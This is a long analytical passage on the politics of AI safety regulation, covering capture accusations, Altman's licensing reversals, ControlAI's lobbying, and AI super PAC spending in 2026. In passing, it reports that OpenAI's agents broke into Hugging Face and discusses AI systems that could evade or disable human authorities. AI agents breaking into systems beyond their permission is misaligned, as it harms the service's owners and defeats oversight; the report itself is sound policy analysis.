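Critics also say that company heads warn of disaster because the warnings are profitable. The most common charge is that company heads want rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued this in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, when sincere religious reformers wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. On this view, Hinton might be a sincere reformer, but company heads who ask for licensing would profit from it as the bootleggers did.

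In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for the number of state AI bills. LeCun has likewise said that big companies may influence the rules to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*.

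*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) notes that Anthropic emphasises catastrophic risks in public while presenting its own safety frameworks as models for other developers. This is a fair description, but it doesn't show Anthropic's motive, because a company that sincerely feared its technology would probably also write a safety framework and recommend it.

The other version of the charge is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. LeCun rejects this version. He told Forlini that company heads who say AI could kill everybody are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The public's fear of AI and the fight over data centres suggest he has a point, though the warnings might still impress investors.

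Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. The 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, were with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They named agenda-setting most often as a channel of industry influence, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. The status of company heads, whom politicians like to be seen agreeing with, came up in 7.

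The agenda-setting that the experts described mostly involved arguments against regulation. Companies told policymakers that rules would help China win an AI race, or that making AI safer meant less innovation. They also ran workshops on which risks mattered and promoted voluntary safety policies as models for the law. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and only three talked about companies using the rules against competitors. One of these three thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy.

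The interviews took place before SB 1047 was introduced or only weeks after, so the experts could not comment on how companies behaved once a strict bill came close to passing. The sample was also small and chosen partly for convenience. But the study usefully defines capture as industry influence that produces a policy harmful to the public interest. Under this definition, a company head's motive is not enough to show capture, and critics must also show what is wrong with the rule he supports. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some of the accusations are sincere, and their examples include statements by Andreessen and LeCun.

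When Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025, he pointed to the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. A start-up would have to become very large before the law cost it much, so the law is a poor way to keep start-ups out of the market. It is less clear that Anthropic gave up anything by supporting SB 53, because it already published a safety framework, which is the law's central requirement. A former congressional staff member whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have to spend as much.

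Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence against the charge, because the bill would have bound his own company. But he was suing OpenAI at the time, and may have liked that the bill would impose its duties on OpenAI too.

Self-interest is an even weaker explanation for warnings from people who left. When Ng suggested in 2023 that large companies were using talk of extinction for their own ends, Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned before his Anthropic shares vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. He also signed the employees' letter that California's legislative staff quoted in their analysis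 of SB 1047, so at least one warning that reached a legislature came from someone who had risked a lot of money to be free to give it.

LeCun has a different explanation for some of these people. He says many people working on AI safety have an agenda, which he identifies with effective altruism, a philosophical movement that pays close attention to the risk of extinction from AI. He calls the movement toxic and Amodei "deluded". Amodei has denied being a member. Giving up money does little to answer this accusation, because a committed believer would do the same. But shared beliefs don't make a claim false, and legislators can verify many of the claims themselves, including that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

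### Altman on licensing

Sam Altman's changing position on licensing has probably made lawmakers more suspicious of company heads than anyone's accusations have. In early 2023 he told an interviewer that the bad outcome from AI was "lights-out for all of us", according to Fortune (2023). That May he asked the Senate for an agency that could license the most capable models. A few days later, OpenAI proposed an international body for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said that less capable models should not need licences or audits. The same week, he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark.

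Altman's support for regulation narrowed as the proposals became more concrete. In a podcast interview in May 2024 he still wanted an international agency to test the most powerful systems, but said he was very nervous about regulation going too far. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that August. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later, Altman told the Senate that he opposed requiring government approval before release and that companies could hardly follow 50 different sets of state rules.

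In 2026 he moved part of the way back toward his 2023 position. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. In September he agreed with Amodei that the industry had to pace itself, promised to admit outside evaluators and signed the White House accord. None of this amounted to the licensing he had asked for in 2023, because no government body would be able to refuse a model's release.

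This record fits the experts' fear of weak regulation better than the theory that company heads want licensing to shut out competitors. OpenAI was a market leader in both 2023 and 2025, so it had much the same reason to want a barrier in both years, yet Altman asked for licensing in 2023 and argued against it in 2025. He was most enthusiastic about licensing when Congress had no bill to create it, and the idea he still supports, an international agency, would need an agreement between governments that is nowhere near completion. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private.

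Altman may also have changed his position in good faith, since he could reasonably have decided that the models of 2025 were less dangerous than he had feared two years earlier, or that Chinese companies were now close enough to make delay risky. He did not describe the change as a reversal, so outsiders cannot tell why he made it. Whatever his reason, the effect on lawmakers is much the same. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing in their 2023 framework, but by 2025 opponents of licensing could quote Altman against it, even though he had earlier asked the Senate for it.

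### Opponents with formal power

Sacks could oppose the state bills from within the White House as well as on social media. The White House wanted a single light federal standard in place of state AI laws, but Congress had refused to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill also failed.

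On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that tried to achieve some of this without Congress. He directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also made Sacks one of the officials advising the task force on which laws to challenge, and asked him to help draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions that included child safety.

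An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act the following week, and Illinois passed its frontier AI law in 2026. But both states have Democratic governors, who had little to fear from defying Trump, unlike a Republican legislature.

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Utah's HB 286 as much like the law Newsom had signed in California. Both had the same computing and revenue thresholds and required safety plans, as well as incident reports within 15 days. The Utah bill also required child protection plans for large chatbots that minors were likely to use, and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager. A House committee approved the bill with no votes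 against it.

On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, who had the most say over whether the Senate would vote on the bill. It told him that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", meaning that no amendment would satisfy it. The bill then died in the Senate. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and many bills run out of time, so the letter may not have been the only cause. But it is hard to think of a public warning about AI that had such a clear effect on one bill.

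Defying the White House did not stop Fiefia from winning a seat in the state senate. On 23 June he beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. A week earlier he had joined 203 state lawmakers from 42 states in a letter against the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the draft Great American AI Act. He won the general election in November, so he can propose the bill again in the chamber where it died.

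Fiefia's primary win is the best evidence against the idea that White House opposition makes AI safety too risky for Republicans. However, few voters choose candidates over AI, and Fiefia had other achievements likely to appeal to voters, including a law that lets people move their data between social media services. His win shows that the fight over HB 286 didn't ruin his candidacy, but not that it helped. Other Republicans may draw a different lesson from Utah because the bill failed.

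Andreessen has political influence without holding office. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that Andreessen's firm announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. According to this expert, many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm's money gave its opinion a weight that Hinton's lacks, because Hinton can embarrass a legislator but has no comparable fund to spend on opposing one.

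### When an issue acquires a party

Utah's House committee could agree on HB 286 partly because AI did not yet belong clearly to either party. Jacobson and colleagues studied how such agreement starts to break down. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found that 65 per cent wanted to begin regulating AI instead of waiting, with no significant difference between the parties. About 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans thought that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties disagreed about what to do, with two-thirds of Democrats preferring formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Only about 2 per cent of the offices contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

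Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a partisan fight: how its supporters define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area they attach it to. They traced this in four state laws. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial met resistance while its supporters talked about racial bias. After its supporters dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias and kept the transparency provisions, the legislature passed it unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews had bipartisan support. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity.

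The choice of speakers seemed to matter in Colorado. In 2021 insurance companies opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, and civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. In 2022 six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. The bills covered different subjects and the 2022 opponents were less organised, so the academics' support was not the only possible reason for the Republican votes. In the survey, though, both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that credible academics can keep both parties involved, while technology executives or civil rights groups may provoke the party that distrusts them.

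That favours Hinton and Bengio over Altman as messengers, as long as the public sees them as scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Americans also trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because many people think AI research has dangerous unintended consequences, ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports. This may harm Hinton less than his colleagues, since he shares that concern. *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025), which covers the same research by Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues, reports that views of AI scientists were less politicised than views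 of climate scientists.

People judge a politician's warning partly by his party. Geoffrey Cohen's experiment on party loyalty suggests that some Republicans would discount a warning from Bernie Sanders simply because he gave it. The low Republican turnout at his briefing with Hinton fits this, but Trump had called the danger a hoax two days earlier, so the turnout is weak evidence about Sanders himself.

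A bill's proposed remedy may put off more Republicans than its messenger does. Sanders and Casar want a new federal department, and in Jacobson and colleagues' survey Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support expanding government's capacity and expertise in AI. Hinton could face the same objection if he presented the bill. Hawley and Blumenthal avoid part of it by giving the work to the existing Energy Department. Because they come from different parties, neither party can easily dismiss their bill as the other's idea. Sanders and Steve Bannon also came from opposite sides, but they had no common remedy to put in a bill.

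## Individual figures compared with organised advocacy

When Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon warned about AI at the same conference in September 2026, they had no bill that both could support. Advocacy groups routinely find wording that people from different parties will endorse, and they do much of this work while AI is out of the news. They also pay people to draft bills, brief lawmakers and their staff, and raise money for elections.

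ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, publishes detailed figures on its advocacy. ControlAI (2026) reported that it achieved the previous year's results with fewer than 15 people, about three of whom dealt with British lawmakers.

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how the British campaign began. As a ControlAI policy adviser, she briefed more than 70 politicians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She first approached politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction. More of them accepted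 a 45-minute briefing than she had expected. When someone did not reply, she wrote again, because lawmakers get so many messages that an answer may depend on whose email is at the top of the inbox.

She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually because they had used ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some peers have none. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assured her that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it. By then the warnings of 2023 had been public for well over a year, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Many lawmakers had evidently not learned even the basic argument from news coverage.

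García Martínez asked the people she briefed to support ControlAI's campaign in public, and one in three did. She gives this support more weight than compliments, because politicians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasn't useful.

Supporters endorse a short statement. It first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then claims that specialised AI brings benefits while superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security", and ends by calling for the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. People had told García Martínez that lawmakers would never sign such strong wording, but it is easier to sign than it looks, because the sentence about extinction commits a signatory only to the fact that eminent people have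 said this. The last sentence asks the government to do what it had already promised.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 supporters among UK lawmakers by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster. By that time, about half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, compared with a third a year earlier. The pitch may have improved, since García Martínez recommends keeping about 80 per cent of it fixed and experimenting with the rest. A growing list of colleagues may also have made signing feel safer, which would be a form of cue-taking. But the two rates may not be comparable, because the later one leaves out people who signed without a meeting.

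lgonza is not a neutral judge. The post comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and has some members in common with it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. They disclose all this. Outsiders can also check many of the supporters for themselves, because ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* displays their names, including that of Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

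Messages from the public won far fewer supporters per contact than meetings did. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten supporters, or at most one for every thousand emails, compared with about one for every two meetings. The emails cost the group very little, though, and some may have made a lawmaker more willing to accept a briefing later. ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people in the US and Britain used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers. Even if all of them had gone to Congress in a single year, they would have made up about 0.2 per cent of its mail.

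### What the signatures add

García Martínez explains why she cited well-known people when she met lawmakers. If she began by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a policy adviser the lawmaker had never heard of. So she began with the extinction statement of May 2023 and handed over the list of signatories. She briefly explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, pointed out Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and waited while the lawmaker read the list. Some lawmakers remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She writes that they then understood that what she was about to explain mattered to laureates and company heads as well as to her.

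The list also helped her with lawmakers who suspected company heads of hyping their products. She could reply that Hinton and Bengio had signed too, that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. She could also describe the signatories as Nobel Prize winners, although Hinton did not win his prize until 17 months after the statement appeared. The prize made his signature more valuable without ControlAI having to ask him for anything.

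This is one of the clearest accounts of how a scientist's fame can influence a legislator, but García Martínez had no comparison group of lawmakers who heard the same pitch without the list. Some of the one in three who signed would probably have done so anyway. Her account does show that the public figures and the advocates each supplied something the other lacked. Hinton had signed the statement in 2023, but many of the lawmakers she met did not know about it until she showed it to them.

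Advocacy groups gathered the lists of prominent signatories. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter of March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement two months later. The pause letter demanded a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. The extinction statement was a single sentence that proposed no policy, so the heads of competing companies could sign it without promising to do anything, which made its list of signatories a better one to show lawmakers.

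An open letter of October 2025 went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists among the signatories Bannon; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. None of them is an authority on AI. They are useful to an organiser because a Republican can point to Bannon and a Democrat to Rice, which may help with voters and colleagues who discount anything from the other party.

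Letters from AI company employees rely less on individual fame. Few legislators would recognise the names of the more than 100 current and former employees who urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047 in September 2024. Their authority came from their employers' names and from how many of them signed. A single resignation such as Jacob Coxon's can attract far more attention, but it is easier to dismiss as one person's opinion.

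A well-known supporter can also get a group into the press. The best-selling historian Yuval Noah Harari endorsed ControlAI's campaign, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) mentioned him in its second paragraph, straight after the number of lawmakers. The rest of the article was mostly an interview with Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who was leading the campaign, and she explained what campaigners wanted from the government.

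### A bill already written

With help from parliamentary lawyers, ControlAI wrote a full draft bill and presented it to the Prime Minister's office. It also worked through its supporters in Parliament. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a government cyber security bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a threat of large-scale harm to human life. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sobel tabled it four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Ted Lieu's kill switch bill reached a committee in Congress.

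On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. Coxon resigned the same day, too late to have had any part in it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill instead relies mainly on the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Because the British definition depends on what a system could do, a regulator might not know that a system was illegal until somebody had built it. ControlAI's draft tries to deal with this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers could use to build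 such a system.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. ControlAI, which published the letter, had spent nearly two years collecting supporters, so it could turn to people who already knew the argument.

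The government did not support the bill. MPs outside the government can introduce private members' bills, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that very few become law because Parliament has so little time for them. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes such bills as mostly a way to raise awareness and pressure ministers. ControlAI decided what the bill would say, which no scientist or company head has managed for a frontier AI bill, but it could not give the bill a realistic chance of passing.

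Miotti, who speaks for ControlAI, credited Coxon's warning with causing lawmakers around the world to "wake up", and called the outcry a prime opportunity to work towards a ban. He added that ControlAI had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices from both parties. He doesn't claim that Sanders and Casar used the draft, and two groups seeking the same ban could easily write similar bills. But his article shows how a group prepares for a sudden warning. ControlAI already had a proposal when Coxon, who had none, gave people a reason to read it.

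### How long campaigns take

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a bill on climate and nature, is the most similar, because it also asks parliamentarians to back a specific position. It won 246 supporters in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year, while ControlAI won 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour's supporters were all at Westminster, whereas a quarter of ControlAI's sat in devolved legislatures, which have less power over AI. Counting only Westminster, ControlAI's rate was about 70 a year, still well ahead.

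Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is the best example of a campaign that ended in a major law. The environmental group launched it in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, to demand binding national limits on emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, a much smaller commitment than backing a bill. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008. This was a rare success for a campaign with an entertainer, but Yorke had the support of an organisation with at least 120 staff and a coalition of more than 100 groups. By 2005 the public also broadly accepted that climate change was a problem, so the campaign did not have to start by explaining it.

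The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, benefited more directly from a famous politician. Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch, and lgonza credits him with giving it momentum and coverage. It won the support of 87 MPs in a year. But 61 per cent of the public supported a referendum before the campaign began, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for one in October 2011. Johnson's signature probably helped spread a demand that was already popular, which is easier than creating one.

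lgonza chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so the comparison can't show how often campaigns succeed. Even in this favourable group, lgonza credits only the Big Ask with a law and the People's Pledge with contributing to constitutional change. For the others, the evidence of success is mostly signatures, members or pledges. This is consistent with the earlier research finding that publicly visible advocacy had almost no effect on policy, though the Big Ask is a clear exception. ControlAI's speed at collecting supporters is therefore weak evidence that it will change the law.

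Organised support can also disappear quickly. The Conservative Environment Network spent more than a decade building a group of over 130 Conservative MPs, and the 2024 general election reduced the group to 49. ControlAI has recruited in several parties and in the House of Lords, whose members don't face elections, so a single election should do it less damage.

### Who gets to see ministers

ControlAI mainly briefs backbench MPs and peers, while companies concentrate on the people who run the government. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its allies in official records from October 2024 to December 2025. ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings, or nearly nine for every one with anybody else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, compared with 28 for all organisations outside the industry.

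The records leave out meetings with MPs, special advisers and civil servants, so the real totals are higher on both sides. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove that the companies got what they wanted. But the imbalance makes it less surprising that ControlAI's supporters include many former ministers while the government opposes its bill.

Company heads can speak directly to the head of government. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. The release records that he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the previous Saturday, asking what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do, and that he would speak to Altman in the coming days. Scientists in the government's AI Security Institute had also briefed him. He announced a cabinet committee on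 AI, which he would chair, and proposed that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. His plan is closer to what Amodei had been asking for than to the ban ControlAI wanted, but it would also have been the obvious choice for a government that wanted to act without stopping the industry.

### Election money

In the US, groups on both sides of the argument also spend money on elections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Nearly every Republican voted to leave states free to regulate AI, whatever they thought of the regulations. State legislators share an interest in keeping that freedom and can organise to defend it, as they did in their June 2026 letter against the shorter freeze in the draft Great American AI Act. Few of them are famous outside their own states, but a member of Congress has reason to listen to politicians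 from home.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it started with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, followed months later with significant backing from Anthropic.

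These networks make it harder to separate individuals from organised advocacy. Amodei warned about AI in essays and interviews and, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), also gave $1 million to Public First. Altman publicly supported pacing the industry while the president of his company, OpenAI, was paying for a campaign against strict rules. A lawmaker who wanted to know what OpenAI's leaders thought had good reason to look at their donations as well as their speeches.

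Sledge compares the strategy to that of Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake raised a large sum and used it to punish a few opponents and reward allies in both parties. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost in 2024 after Fairshake spent more than $40 million against him. Other politicians could see that supporting cryptocurrency regulation might put their seats at risk.

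Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, the state legislator who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, when he ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe seat in New York City. His programme included independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts total spending by all the AI groups at more than $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39 per cent, with most of the votes counted.

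Bores, the best-known legislator in AI safety, lost, but it's hard to say that Leading the Future caused his defeat. By Transformer's count, groups that favour AI safety rules spent well over twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The retiring congressman endorsed Lasher, as did Governor Kathy Hochul, who had once employed him as her policy director. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave Lasher at least $10 million of support, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. Some observers thought the attacks had actually made Bores better known. The industry's money helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supported regulation. He had campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies involved that he would not take his cues from either of them.

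Punishing Bores could still have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring bills like his. That effect would be nearly impossible to measure, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. Illinois did enact its frontier AI law the month after the primary, although its legislature had already done most of the work on it.

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone, and that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. He attributes this caution to the public's growing dislike of data centres and fear for jobs. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where donations can win allies but are unlikely to change the result.

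In Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race, committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans in close races whom either network supported also lost. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. With a swing that large, many of these Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. The results are better evidence that AI money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans than that it put voters off.

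Some of the donors seem to have lost confidence. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats a *New York Times* report that Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million in September. The spending model also looked weaker by November. Brown ran for the Senate again and won, although the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to stop him.

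AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White. Elon Musk alone spent more than five times as much. The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts his donations for the election cycle at over $445 million, including $205 million in Texas for Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate who lost. Musk was supporting Republicans generally, not campaigning for AI rules. His spending also worked against his public position on AI to some extent, because he was funding the party less inclined to regulate.

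### New campaigns after the election

In the first week of December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. AP reports that the group based the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, argued that a halt would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write good laws. The campaign began three months after Coxon resigned and a month before the new Congress. A person in the middle of a news story usually can't choose their timing the way an organisation can. The campaign is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

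Advocacy groups already disagreed about what to demand, and Irreplaceable has added a call to stop every frontier model. ControlAI would ban only superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Miotti argues that only slowing development would not reduce the risk of extinction. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, which are useful only if development continues. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public was paying more attention and state laws were putting pressure on Congress. Organised groups can provide bill text, but lawmakers who want to act on a warning still have to choose between incompatible proposals.

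### How individuals and groups compare

Accountability is the hardest quality to compare, because it depends on who can check a claim and who can remove the person making it. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, which let Sledge trace the money, but they don't stand for election. Politicians do, and voters rejected Bores. Neither disclosure rules nor elections can hold Hinton or Coxon to a forecast, although both have reputations to lose.

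| | Individual figures | Organised groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days | ControlAI's tools produced about 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers |
| Access | Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis himself. Only one Republican senator came to Hinton's briefing | ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 but had about one recorded ministerial meeting. The industry and its allies had at least 530 |
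| Bill text | Coxon proposed no bill. Altman's idea of licensing appeared in a Senate framework in 2023 but not in a law | ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill, which the government opposes. Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025 and became law, much amended, in September 2026 |
| Persistence | Coxon's thread gained only about 6 per cent of its views in its last three measured days. Hinton has kept warning since 2023 | ControlAI took 21 months to get from its first approaches to Sobel's bill. The Conservative Environment Network lost most of its MPs in one election |
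| Cost | A post is free, but Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth | ControlAI won 125 supporters with about three staff. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats |
| Accountability | Altman dropped his licensing proposal without describing it as a reversal. Voters could reject Bores | Super PACs must report their donors. ControlAI chooses which results to publish |

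## Whether the laws and promises last

ControlAI can keep briefing lawmakers long after the public has forgotten Jacob Coxon's thread, but its work will achieve little if governments drop the rules they adopt. The first wave of warnings came three years ago, long enough to see what happened to the responses, which included an American executive order, two government testing institutes, a British promise of a law and European rules for general-purpose AI.

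### Signs of a lasting response

Five signs that a response will last are fairly easy to check:

- a legislature passed it, so one official cannot cancel it
- it has its own funding
- an office has the staff and powers to enforce it
- it has survived a change of government
- other governments have copied it.

They are signs of durability only. A bad law can show all five, and a company may keep a promise that shows none.

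Even a statute can be undone after it passes. The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major US reforms after enactment in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but Congress soon began adding new ones. Airline deregulation, enacted in 1978, lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines spent heavily on new route networks. Hardly anyone then had both the power and the motive to restore the old system. Patashnik concluded that a reform lasts when it breaks up the institutions behind the old policy and gives people something to lose from a reversal. On this view, an AI safety law would be more secure once auditors earned their living from it and developers had paid to comply.

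Laws that legislators write in a hurry also risk being overreactions, which Moshe Maor's *Policy Overreaction* (2012) defines as policies that impose real or perceived costs on society without benefits to offset them. Egypt's order to slaughter its pigs during the 2009 swine flu outbreak is a clear example, because people were catching the disease from one another. The definition is hard to apply to frontier AI, where the main benefit of a law would be preventing a catastrophe. Andrew Ng could call California's SB 1047 an overreaction and Geoffrey Hinton could deny it, and no available evidence would settle the disagreement. It is easier to check whether a bill that follows an incident would have applied to that incident.

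### What became of the 2023 responses

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised. Its main requirement for developers, to report large training runs and safety tests, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

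The order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations lasted much longer. It reappeared in SB 1047, in its successor SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act, the main safety bill in the House, which covers only developers that train models above the threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Drafters need some definition of a frontier model, and companies already knew the one in the order.

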